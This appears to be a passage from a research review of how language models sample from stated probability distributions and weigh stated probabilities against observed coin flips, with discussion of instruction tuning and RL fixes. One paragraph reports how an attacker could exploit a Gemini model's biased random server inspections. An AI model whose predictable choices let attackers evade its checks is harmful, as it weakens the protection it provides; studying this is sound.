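On the fourth target, gpt-4o avoided the banned numbers 2, 3 and 4 but did not split its answers evenly between 1 and 5. A model that repeats a single answer could avoid banned numbers by luck, so a separate test gives better evidence that exclusions affect its answers. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, gpt-4o chose 42 in 78 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it never did, and it chose 37 most often, in 52 percent of calls. On the fifth target, however, it also never chose an option that should have come up 30 percent of the time, so its draws did not distinguish an unlikely option from an impossible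 one.

Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages to test whether they affected the model's answers. With A at 30 percent and B at 70, the model answered B in all 200 calls. It had answered A every time when given no percentages, so the percentages clearly had an effect. The model seems to have treated them as an indication of which option to pick.

The token probabilities fit this reading. With no percentages in the prompt, they favoured A over B by about 670 to 1. Asking for A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent made B far less likely, raising the odds to about 2.5 million to 1. A higher temperature can't correct this, because reaching 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17 and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

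Rewording the request didn't help much either. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for single draws on five targets, and the average total variation distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. One of the eight included twenty samples that matched the requested proportions, but this only reduced the distance from 0.52 to 0.50.

Another version had the model write down a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, a number below 0.70 meant A. This procedure would work with a truly random number, but the model's numbers for that target all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time.

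When Jang and colleagues asked for the whole distribution in one call, the average distance fell to 0.03, whether the model wrote probabilities or a list of twenty outcomes. The list was also a description of the distribution, because its order hardly changed between calls. When they asked for a list of one, the model went back to its single answer.

### Other models, and what instruction tuning does

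Jang and colleagues repeated the tests on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3.2, all since superseded. Every model could list outcomes in the right proportions, with errors of at most 0.05. When asked for one outcome per call, the models missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and target. The size of the error varied. On a 70/30 target, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time, while GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer in 77 percent of calls, which is close to correct.

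A broader test, *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results. It set 20 models 448 sampling problems, including named distributions, short random programs and shuffled lists. A model passed a problem if a lenient statistical test could not tell its 100 answers from the true distribution. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super, passed 33 percent of the problems, GPT-5.4 passed 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5 percent. When the test used only two answers per problem, Claude's pass rate was 98 percent, so one or two replies rarely reveal the fault. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 0 to 3.5 percentage points in the four models tested with and without it. Many of the problems call for decimal numbers from continuous distributions, which is harder than choosing a face of a die.

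Gu and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit the bias. They told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. An attacker who learns the pattern will hit the server that the model inspects least. If the model inspected all four equally often, the attacker would succeed 75 percent of the time. Against three Gemini models, the attacker would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of the time.

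Much of the problem seems to come from instruction tuning. Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5. The base models also sampled poorly, each missing two of the five targets by more than 0.20. Gu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they asked for a random digit and read the token probabilities. The tuned OLMo 3 put 69 percent probability on "3", while its base version gave each digit between 6 and 14 percent.

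One objection to Jang and colleagues' comparison is that the base models had three worked examples in their prompts, while the tuned models had none. A further experiment addressed this by keeping the prompt fixed and adding the difference between tuned and base weights to the base model in steps. In Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125% of it. Further training on trillions of non-instruction tokens caused no such increase. Jang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that rewards for single answers are part of the cause, since a model maximises them by repeating its best answer.

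Abaskohi and colleagues report the opposite, that tuning slightly improved three small models, but their figures don't clearly support this. The base version of Qwen3.5-2B passed 16.6 percent of the text and code problems, while the tuned version passed 12.6 percent of the text problems and 14.4 percent of the code problems.

### Training a model to sample what it states

If post-training causes the problem, different post-training might fix it. Arabi and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model. For five of six families of distributions, the model could name the family and its parameters at least 90 percent of the time. But when a prompt described a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a token probability of 0.678.

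They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-rewarded answers more likely. The variant they used, group relative policy optimisation, draws a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in this case) and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. No single draw from a 70/30 distribution is right or wrong, so there is no obvious way to reward one. Scoring the group as a whole doesn't work either, because all 64 answers then get the same reward and subtracting the average leaves zero.

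Arabi and colleagues instead reward each answer according to how often the rest of the group gave it. If q(x) is the stated probability of outcome x, and p̂(x) is its share of the other 63 answers, an answer of x earns

2 (q(x) − p̂(x))

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the group contains 60 As and 4 Bs. For each A, 59 of the other 63 answers are also A, so the reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.94), or about −0.47. Each B gets 2 × (0.30 − 0.05), or about 0.50. After subtracting the group's average of −0.41, each A is left with −0.06 and each B with 0.92, so training makes B more likely. With 45 As and 19 Bs, which is close to the target, the rewards are close to zero.

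This works because training on the reward reduces, on average, the distance between the model's distribution and the target. That distance is the sum of (π(x) − q(x))² over all outcomes, where π(x) is the model's probability of x, and it is zero only when the model matches the target everywhere. Its slope with respect to π(x) is 2(π(x) − q(x)), and the reward estimates this slope with the sign reversed. Subtracting the group average slightly biases the model towards fewer outcomes. Arabi and colleagues prove that, with groups of 64, this shifts the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

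The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. A simpler version rewarded only the direction of the error, +1 for an outcome that came up too rarely and −1 for one that came up too often. It did about as well on most targets. But on Zipf distributions, which have long tails of rare outcomes, the median distance ended at 0.60 instead of 0.10.

After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, the model's probability of heads for the coin fell from 0.678 to 0.041, still eight times the stated value. Excluding Zipf distributions, training removed 79 percent of the error beyond sampling noise on the distributions it used, and 67 percent on the same families with new parameters. On five families the model had not trained on, it removed 36 percent, while the best method based on prompting or decoding removed 19 percent. Scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following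 hardly changed. Arabi and colleagues report in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) that their supervised training also improved sampling on unfamiliar families.

It is unclear whether the reward would work on a model as extreme as gpt-4o. If all 64 answers are A, they earn the same reward, and subtracting the average again leaves nothing to learn from. A trained model's draws would be more informative in conflict experiments, but the training rewards the model for matching stated distributions, which might teach it to favour descriptions over samples.

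### Which conflict experiments are exposed

Experiments that count an instruction-tuned model's draws are the most likely to mislead if the model always gives the likelier outcome. Suppose a prompt describes a coin as landing heads 70 percent of the time, and a growing list of flips gradually lowers the model's estimate from 0.70 to 0.40. The model keeps answering heads until its estimate passes one half, then switches to tails, so the samples appear to have no effect at first and then to override the description completely. The problem is worse in tests for phantom possibilities, because a model that never chooses an option with a stated probability of 30 percent may never choose a 5 or a 6 either, even if it still assigns them some probability.

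This problem mostly doesn't affect experiments where the model must give the single best answer or the output that a rule requires, because repeating the most likely answer is then correct.

Reading token probabilities does not avoid the confound, because the collapse is already present in them. Coin-flip experiments like those of Gupta and colleagues therefore have the same problem, unless the model matches the stated bias before any flips appear. Models can pass that check with some wordings. When Mondal and colleagues stopped the text just before the number, Llama-3.3-70B gave each face of a fair die a probability close to one sixth. But when Jang and colleagues asked the same model for a uniform draw from 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94 percent of calls. Stopping the text before the outcome does not always work, as GPT-4o's answer about the marbles shows, so researchers have to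 test each wording on each model without samples first.

Asking the model to state the whole distribution avoids the collapse. In the tests above, the model could copy the figures from the prompt. When the description and the samples conflict, it has no agreed figure to copy, but Jang and colleagues' work on opinion surveys suggests that the method still helps. In that work, gpt-4o had to estimate how the public had answered 100 questions from American polls. Its stated distributions were on average 0.22 from the real ones, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated respondents, one per call.

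Researchers can help a model sample from a distribution by putting a random number in the prompt. Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to draw one of seven colours. Given 0.639, Qwen3-32B divided the interval into seven equal parts and returned the fifth colour. With this method, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters passed statistical tests for both uniform and bell-shaped distributions. In an experiment where the description and the samples conflict, varying the number would show how much of the interval the model assigns to a 5 or a 6. But the model has to work out the division in its reasoning, so the forecast measured this way may differ from the one behind an immediate answer.

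## Do observed coin flips outweigh a stated probability?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that "in-context evidence outweighs explicit bias instructions". Their bias instructions are descriptions, such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time". The conclusion rests mainly on comparing an experiment where the prompt stated a bias but showed no flips with one where it showed flips but stated no bias. The flips moved the models' forecasts much more than the statements did, but this comparison doesn't show what a model does when the two disagree.

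### A stated bias without flips

Gupta and colleagues used small models from 2024 or earlier: Gemma-2-2B, Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and OLMoE, several in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They also used the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models answered without reasoning.

The researchers measured a model's forecast by stopping the text just before the outcome, as in "I just flipped a coin, and it came up", and reading the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". They averaged the results across 50 such sentences because wording affects them. For the instruction-tuned versions, they put a request for a coin flip in the user's turn and started the model's reply with the unfinished sentence.

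With no bias stated in the prompt, every model leaned towards heads, some of them strongly. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the coins land on heads X percent of the time and varied X from 0 to 100. The base models barely responded, and generally kept giving heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent whatever the value of X.

The scores are total variation distances from the stated bias. A model that gives heads a probability of 70 percent whatever the prompt states is at a distance of 0.5 when the stated bias is 20 percent, 0.2 when it is 50 percent and 0 when it is 70 percent. A low score when the stated bias is near 70 percent is therefore not evidence that the statement affected the model.

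The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, though they still leaned towards heads. They improved most when the stated bias was 0 or 100 percent. At those values the right forecast puts all the probability on one word, and instruction-tuned models tend to do that anyway, as Jang and colleagues found. So the improvement shows that the stated bias affected which word the models chose, but not that they could match their probabilities to a figure like 30 percent. Within the Pythia family, larger models matched a stated bias no better than smaller ones.

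Some of the failure may come from the prompt's wording, which mentions only heads. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) tested Llama-3.1 on four descriptions of a random variable that is either 0 or 1. The model's samples were better calibrated when the prompt gave the probabilities of both values, but they were noticeably biased under all four wordings. Naming both sides of the coin would therefore probably have improved the scores but not fully corrected them.

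### Flips without a stated bias

In the second experiment, the prompt contained a run of outcomes, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on heads, then on tails", and the model predicted the next one. As few as three flips brought the predictions significantly closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips generally brought them closer still. Extra rolls helped in the same way in the dice results reported in an appendix.

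Even after 100 flips, a gap remained between the models' predictions and the coin's true bias. A shortage of evidence can't explain this gap, because an ideal reasoner who starts with no opinion about the coin would usually be within 0.05 of the true bias by then. In the Pythia family, the 12-billion-parameter model mostly did worse than the smaller ones.

A further test suggests a reason. Gupta and colleagues built a sequence of 100 flips in which the first 50 came from a coin with a 75 percent chance of heads and the last 50 from one with a 25 percent chance. They then compared the models' forecasts, flip by flip, with two versions of the Beta update. The ordinary version adds 1 to a for each head and 1 to b for each tail. The other version first shrinks both counts by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1:

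a ← γa + 1 after heads, b ← γb + 1 after tails

with the other count only shrinking. The forecast is still a/(a+b), but a flip from i flips ago now counts as γⁱ of a flip, so old flips fade.

Twenty flips after the switch, the ordinary update still puts the probability of heads at about 0.60, because it gives the first 50 flips full weight. With γ at 0.88, the discounted update is already down to about 0.29. The models' forecasts looked much more like the discounted version, and in some cases matched it almost perfectly.

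The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives a rough measure of how many recent flips a forecast draws on. The most recent flip alone has a share of 1−γ in the forecast. For the factors that Gupta and colleagues fitted, this works out as follows:

| Model | Fitted γ | Flips remembered | Share of the latest flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 12% |
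| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 53% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 69% |

Llama-3.1-8B has a memory of about eight flips, and its instruction-tuned version has a memory of about two. In the tuned version, the latest flip counts for more than all the earlier ones combined. Gupta and colleagues say that instruction tuning generally shortens the memory, but their table compares only three pairs of base and tuned models, and the tuned version of Mistral has a longer memory than the base version.

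Such a short memory alone would keep the forecast from settling on the coin's true probability, however many flips are added. If a coin lands heads 20 percent of the time and γ is 0.88, the forecast keeps varying around 0.20 with a typical error of about 0.10. With γ at 0.47, the typical error is about 0.24. These figures assume that a γ fitted to a changing coin also holds for a steady one, which the fit doesn't show.

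Gupta and colleagues describe the updates as broadly Bayesian and attribute most of the deviations to poor starting forecasts. The discount factors fit this account poorly. Discounting older flips makes sense if the coin may change, as this one did, but a memory of two flips would suit only a coin that changes almost constantly.

Newer measurements also point to errors in how models update. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a coin of unknown bias, one per turn of a conversation. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to one half, and those of the larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. Part of the overshoot may come from the prompt, which asked the models to "Predict the next flip" by choosing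 heads or tails. The best answer to that question is the likelier side, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on tails may still have judged the coin's bias correctly.

### Did the statement and the flips ever disagree?

Gupta and colleagues say that the flips replace the explicit description. The results for Llama-3.1-8B therefore come from prompts with flips alone, as do the results in Appendix E for other models and for a longer run of 200 flips. The discount factors also come from plain lists of flips.

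The exception is Pythia, for which two chart captions mention a biasing statement alongside the flips. One chart, in the main text, covers a bias of 20 percent, and the other, in Appendix E, covers all the biases. Both captions give a single value for the bias, so the statement and the flips apparently agreed. Neither the paper nor its appendices describe a prompt that states one bias and shows flips generated with a different one.

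For the base models, it is still reasonable to guess that observed flips outweigh a stated probability. If a sentence hardly affects the forecast when it is the only information in the prompt, it is unlikely to stop twenty flips from changing the forecast. The guess is much weaker for instruction-tuned models, which did respond to statements of 0 and 100 percent. A prompt that says the coin always lands heads and then lists several tails would have been an informative test, but no such test is reported.

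The discount factors lead to the same guess. γ shrinks the weight of everything before the latest flip, including the counts that represent the starting opinion. Suppose again that the word "fair" counts as twenty imaginary flips and is followed by twenty real flips, with sixteen heads spread evenly through the list. Without discounting, the forecast was 0.65. With γ at 0.88, the statement fades to the weight of 1.6 flips against 7.7 for the real ones, and the forecast is about 0.75. With γ at 0.47, almost nothing is left of the statement. A model could therefore give a description its full weight at first and still end up following the flips. But Gupta and colleagues fitted γ without any such description, and one at the top of a prompt may not fade like an old flip, because a model can refer back to it at every step.

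### Random flips and repeating patterns in GPT-3.5

An earlier study, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), gave models a description of a coin along with flips that contradicted it. The study mainly used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

They first tested how well models follow a stated probability when writing a whole list of flips. The prompt asked for samples from a weighted coin and gave the chances of heads and tails. For each of 13 probabilities, they collected 200 lists and kept the first 50 flips of each. On average, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 came close to the stated probability, and their lists varied less from one to the next than lists from a real coin would. So a stated probability could steer models of that period, at least when they wrote a list instead of forecasting one flip.

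The exception was a stated probability of exactly 50 percent, at which the models mostly wrote heads and tails in strict alternation. They did not do this at 49 or 51 percent. If a prompt describes a fair coin and shows alternating flips, a model that continues the alternation might therefore have alternated without seeing the flips. Patterns such as heads, tails, tails are a better test of whether the flips influence the model.

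In the main experiment, the model had to continue a list of flips that already repeated a short pattern. Bigelow and colleagues added up the probability of every six-flip continuation that kept the pattern going. For heads, tails, tails, only 3 of the 64 possible continuations keep it going, so a model that treated the flips as random would give those a total probability of about 5 percent. Across the predictions reported after 6, 12 and 18 flips, text-davinci-003 went from random-looking output to repeating the pattern, and by 39 flips its predictions followed the pattern strongly. On longer patterns, a later model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, came to put almost all its probability on continuing the pattern, while text-davinci-003 changed more gradually and never reached as high a probability.

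The prompt in these runs left open whether the samples came from a fair coin or from "some non-random algorithm", so a repeating pattern didn't contradict it. In an appendix, however, Bigelow and colleagues report similar results when the prompt mentioned only a fair coin with a 50 percent chance of each side. In that case the flips did conflict with the description, and they outweighed it.

An ideal reasoner would also have stopped believing the coin was fair at about the same point. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the list repeats a pattern of three flips, with all eight patterns equally likely, and otherwise assumes a fair coin. The first three flips always fit one of the eight patterns, so they don't change this probability. Each later flip that continues the pattern doubles the odds in favour of a pattern, because that flip would be certain under a repeating pattern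 but has a probability of one half with a fair coin. The probability of a pattern is 6 percent after 9 flips, 34 percent after 12, 80 percent after 15 and 97 percent after 18.

Bigelow and colleagues take the sudden change as evidence that the model selects one explanation at a time, because they expect averaging over several explanations to produce a steady, gradual shift. But the figures above come from averaging, and they show most of the shift happening within nine flips. Either process would produce a fast switch when every new flip doubles the odds.

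Another possible explanation is that the long, repetitive list made the model lose track of the request at the top of the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues tested this by taking ten multiple-choice questions and adding alternating heads and tails where the answer should have been. On most of them, text-davinci-003 still had a high probability of breaking off the list to answer, even after hundreds of tokens. So the list did not generally make the model lose track of the prompt. The test is less convincing about the coin, because patterned flips look like an answer to a request for flips but not to a biology question.

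They also asked directly whether a list came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. For repeating patterns, text-davinci-003 at first gave a high probability to "random", then switched to "non-random" within a few flips, though the exact point varied by pattern. For flips from a real fair coin, its average probability for "random" settled at about 0.6 and stayed there as the lists got longer, so the switch depended on the pattern and not just on the length of the list.

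The flips have an especially strong effect because they appear at the start of the model's own answer. The prompt therefore shows a request for random flips followed by an answer that has so far not provided them. A model continuing that answer will predict more of the same, whether or not it has inferred anything about the coin.

### A strong belief against balanced evidence

In the coin experiments, the model's initial belief comes from the prompt or from a habit such as favouring heads. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates scientific hypotheses, tests them on data, and looks for results that shift a model's beliefs. An update dated February 2026 reports a small diagnostic of how evidence in the prompt affects a belief GPT-4o already held.

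Agarwal and colleagues estimate a model's belief in a hypothesis by asking it many times whether the hypothesis is true and counting the answers. For the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan", the estimate was 0.96. After they added 25 supporting facts and 25 contradicting facts to the prompt, it fell to 0.51, whereas an explicit Bayesian update carried out outside the model gave 0.74. They conclude that the evidence in the prompt wiped out the model's earlier belief, and they suspect that instruction tuning is the cause.

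The paper's formula produces 0.74 by adding the counts of answers given before and after the evidence. Because both groups contain the same number of answers, the result has to lie about halfway between 0.96 and 0.51, so it is not an independent standard. The formula also has a setting that changes the weight of the evidence. If the evidence counted five times as much as the prior, the result would be about 0.59.

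It is also unclear on other grounds whether 0.74 is right. If the hypothesis is simply true or false, each fact multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by some amount. Twenty-five facts for it and twenty-five equally strong facts against it cancel out, so the belief should stay at 0.96, and a fall to 0.51 is a serious error. If the belief is instead treated like the bias of a coin, a fall to 0.51 is nearly correct, because fifty balanced observations should pull the belief most of the way to one half unless the earlier opinion was very firm.

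The starting figure may also be too high. Agarwal and colleagues point out that yes-or-no answers exaggerate a moderate belief, because a model that leans towards "true" gives that answer nearly every time. They replaced the two options with five, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", but don't say which version the diagnostic used. The diagnostic covered only one hypothesis and one model, so it is best taken as a sign that evidence in a prompt can override what a model learned in training. It doesn't test how a model weighs a stated probability, because the prompt never gave the 0.96.

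### Why a stated bias may not reach the next flip

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more direct test, in which nine open models received information about a coin in several forms. Some prompts showed a record of up to 64 flips. Others summarised the record as counts, such as 48 heads and 16 tails, reported a probability from a source of known accuracy, or told the model to assume a probability. The researchers measured the forecast either as the probability of heads as the next item in the list, which they call the continuation, or as the model's estimate of how many of the next 100 tosses would land heads. An ideal reasoner would give the same answer both ways.

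The slope of each effect is the number of percentage points the forecast moves when the share of heads or the probability given in the prompt rises by one point. In the continuation, Llama-3.1-8B's forecast had a slope of 0.74 for the share of heads in a record of 64 flips and 0.01 for a reported probability. Raising the share of heads from 25 to 75 percent would thus raise the forecast by about 37 percentage points, compared with half a point for the same change in the reported probability.

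When the model gave an estimate, the order reversed. Across the three smallest models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B), reported or assumed probabilities moved the estimate with slopes of 0.5 to 1.0, while the record of 64 flips had slopes of only 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32. The estimates alone would suggest that a stated probability outweighs observed flips.

Li and colleagues offer this as one reason for the result of Gupta and colleagues, who measured next-token probabilities. The statement reached the model but hardly affected those probabilities. Li and colleagues suggest that the form of the information determines which measurements it affects. The model can use a stated figure directly in an estimate, but it has to compress a list of flips into a number first. The list is already in the form that a continuation needs.

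Two other results fit this account. When Qwen3-8B first wrote out sixteen imagined flips of the coin, the slope relating its continuation to the assumed probability rose from 0.10 to 0.93. The imagined flips matched the assumption, and the model continued them. When the model instead wrote out a count of the heads in the record, its estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.96.

The contrast is less clear in other models. Qwen3-8B's continuation followed the reported probabilities with a slope of 0.38, about half what an ideal reasoner's might be, and followed the record with a slope of 0.45. The wording of the question also matters. When Li and colleagues asked for the chance of heads on the next toss instead of the number in 100, the smaller models' estimates followed the record with slopes of 0.43 to 0.66. With the original question, larger models followed the record more closely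 than smaller ones did, with slopes of 0.59 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for Qwen3.8-27B. An ideal reasoner would also have a slope of 0.97 after 64 flips.

Li and colleagues also put the two sources in conflict by following a reported probability with new flips that were 25 or 75 percent heads. The result again depended on how the question was worded. With one wording, the new flips did not change the forecast at all. With another that should have had the same answer, the report counted for as much as 54 flips. At that weight, a report of 75 percent followed by sixteen flips with four heads would give a forecast of about 64 percent.

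## How many samples is a description worth to a model?

Li and colleagues found that a reported probability could count for as much as 54 flips. This figure measures the report's weight, or how far it moved the forecast compared with new flips. A description with a lot of weight can still make the forecast worse if it is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues instead measure a description's benefit by its effective sample size, which is the number of extra samples a model would need to predict as well without the description as with it.

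To compute it, they first measure the model's average error without the description at different numbers of samples. This gives a baseline curve. They then supply the description with n samples and look for the point n* at which the baseline curve reaches the same error:

ESS = n* − n

If a description and four samples give the same error as fourteen samples alone, the description's effective sample size is 10. A negative value means the description makes predictions worse. The method needs only the errors, so it works on a formula, a small network or a closed commercial model. Its weakness is that each model has its own baseline curve, so a model that learns slowly from samples can get a high score for a description and still predict badly with it.

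### A precise description of the right task

Nguyen and colleagues start with an ideal predictor in linear regression. Each output is a sum of d random inputs, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A description gives an estimate of every coefficient, and the true coefficients scatter around those estimates with standard deviation τ. A description is more specific when this scatter is smaller, so its specificity is defined as the precision c = 1/τ².

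With the description alone, each coefficient adds τ² to the expected squared error, for a total of d/c. A predictor that starts out knowing almost nothing and sees t samples has an error of d/(t − d − 1), as long as t is greater than d + 1. The two errors are equal when

t = c + d + 1

The c in this formula is the precision of the description, counted in samples. The extra d + 1 samples are needed because random inputs cover some combinations of coefficients less well than others, while the description covers them all equally. With five coefficients and τ = 0.1, c is 100 and the description is worth about 106 samples.

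That value declines slowly as real samples arrive, reaching 103 after 100 samples. A description that covers only three of the five coefficients becomes more valuable as samples arrive. It is worth 3.2 samples at first, because the two unknown coefficients cause nearly all the error, and 44 after 100 samples have narrowed those two down.

### Why a small doubt costs so much

These figures assume that the description is certainly about the right task. Now suppose it has reliability p, as in the mixture described earlier. Before any samples, an ideal predictor can't tell whether the description is relevant, so it hedges by multiplying every estimate by p. Its expected error is

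d × [(1 − p²) τ₀² + p² τ²]

where τ₀ is the spread of the coefficients when there is no description. The first term doesn't contain τ, so making the description more precise can't reduce it.

If τ₀ is large, this means the description is worth at most p²d samples. Each of the first few samples determines the coefficients along one of the d directions in which they can vary, so t samples remove a fraction t/d of the initial error. The description removes at most a fraction p², as much as p²d samples do. With five coefficients (d = 5) and a reliability of p = 0.9, that is about four samples.

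In Nguyen and colleagues' numerical example, with τ₀² = 10, raising c from 1 to 100 increases the value of a fully reliable description from 5.9 to 106 samples. With a reliability of 0.9, the same change increases it only from 4.1 to 4.7. At c = 10, even a 1 percent doubt about the description cuts its value from 15.9 samples to 9.0.

Samples lift the limit because they are evidence about whether the description is relevant. After 100 samples, the description with c = 100 and a reliability of 0.9 is worth another 83.5 samples. A fully reliable but vague description that also started at 4.7 samples is worth only 0.45 by then. The two would look equally useful in a prompt without samples. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend adding samples to any instruction that may be wrong, although this helps only if the model uses them to check the instruction.

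The figure p²d is specific to regression, but the limit applies more generally. Under squared error, if a description has probability 1 − p of being irrelevant, at least a fraction 1 − p of the original error remains, whatever the two priors are.

### Networks that learned how far to trust a description

To see whether a trained network can reach these values, Nguyen and colleagues trained small Transformers, the kind of network that language models use, from scratch on the regression task. The description gave the estimated coefficients but not their precision or reliability. Depending on the network, the description was relevant in 100, 99 or 90 percent of the training prompts that included one. When the test conditions matched the training conditions, the networks came close to the ideal. In the case with the largest shortfall, the description was worth 14.3 samples to the network, compared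 with an ideal of 16.1.

When the descriptions' reliability changed between training and testing, the networks kept using the reliability from training. Networks trained at 90 percent reliability multiplied the estimates by about 0.88 even when every test description was right, and got only 60 percent of the ideal value from them. Without samples, the prompt contained no information about the new reliability, because a list of estimated coefficients looks the same whether one list in ten is wrong or none is.

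The opposite change, from descriptions that were always right in training to ones that were right 90 percent of the time in testing, did little harm before the networks saw any samples. When one description in ten is wrong, the error is large anyway, and trusting the description fully increases it by only about 5 percent. But from six samples onwards, these networks predicted worse with the description than without it. They had never encountered a wrong description and kept trusting one after the samples contradicted it, which Cromwell's rule is meant to prevent. Networks trained with just 1 percent irrelevant descriptions did not have this problem.

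How much weight a language model gives a description in its prompt may also depend on how often descriptions were right in its training. These experiments don't test that, because in the ones with language models the prompt states the precision and reliability.

### Weighing a stated mean against a few numbers

In the main language-model task, a prompt lists a few numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and asks for the next number. The description is one extra sentence about the mean, for example that the mean itself came from a normal distribution centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 30. The task calls for a single best forecast, so it is not a problem that a model always gives its most likely answer.

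If the stated standard deviation is τ, the description is as precise as c = 60²/τ² samples. Standard deviations of 60, 30 and 10 therefore correspond to c = 1, 4 and 36. The ideal forecast is

(c × m + n × average) / (c + n)

where m is the stated centre and n is the number of samples. This is the same averaging as with imaginary and real coin flips. If m is 510 and four samples average 560, a description with c = 36 gives (36 × 510 + 4 × 560)/40 = 515. With c = 4 the forecast is 535, and with c = 1 it is 550. The d + 1 from the regression formula disappears because there are no random inputs.

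Nguyen and colleagues gave six models the same 200 tasks. They ran five of the models both with and without reasoning, and Claude Haiku 5.5 only with reasoning. The descriptions were always true, so any disagreement between the stated centre and the samples was due to chance. The experiment therefore tests how models weigh the two sources, not how they handle a false description. The table gives the median effective sample size over prompts with one, two and four samples.

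| Predictor | c = 4, no reasoning | c = 4, reasoning | c = 36, no reasoning | c = 36, reasoning | c = 36 but stated as 4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.5 | 3.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 13.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.9 | 3.3 | 10 | 35 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 35 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 35 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 34* | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not run | 3.3 | not run | 28 | 8.5 |
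| gpt-oss-20b | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 24* | 8.6 |

\* Measured on the ideal predictor's baseline curve, because the model's own curve never falls that low.

Without reasoning, no model reached a third of the ideal value at c = 36. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B had root-mean-square errors within 0.3 of the ideal 9.4. The comparison is cleanest for Opus 4.6, whose two runs differed only in the reasoning setting. For the three open models, the serving software or how the answer was read also changed.

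The other two models had different problems. Haiku 5.5 was far off mainly when it had a single sample, and 28 percent of its replies to those prompts contained no recorded reasoning. gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic errors in about 2 percent of its replies with a description, for example by swapping the two weights. A few large misses can raise squared error a lot, and at c = 4 gpt-oss-20b scored worse with reasoning than without.

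Opus 4.6 without reasoning got worse as it received more samples. At c = 36, its error rose from 13.6 with one sample to 18.1 with four. The true mean was typically about 10 away from the stated centre, so the model would have done better by ignoring the samples and repeating the stated centre, which would have given an error of about 10.

This also means that a score of 35 at c = 36 is weak evidence of correct weighing, since a model that just copied the stated centre would have scored about 34. At c = 4, copying would score only about 2, but four of the models scored 3.3 or more with reasoning, and they also nearly matched the ideal at c = 36. The last column of the table shows a more direct check, in which Nguyen and colleagues kept the accurate centres of the c = 36 descriptions but stated a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10. This change would not affect a model that copied the centre,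 but it lowers the ideal value to 13.7, which is still above 4 because the centres are as accurate as before. The scores of GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B fell to between 11 and 14, so these models were using the stated standard deviation.

### What happens to the weights as samples accumulate

A larger run, with six open models, 2,000 tasks and no reasoning, measured how much weight the description kept as the list of samples grew. The ideal weight is c/(c + n). For models that treat each three-digit number as one token, the researchers could read a whole distribution of forecasts and take its mean. Two of those models gave these weights:

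| Predictor | 1 sample | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, c = 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 2 32B, c = 1 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| gpt-oss-20b, c = 1 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Ideal, c = 36 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
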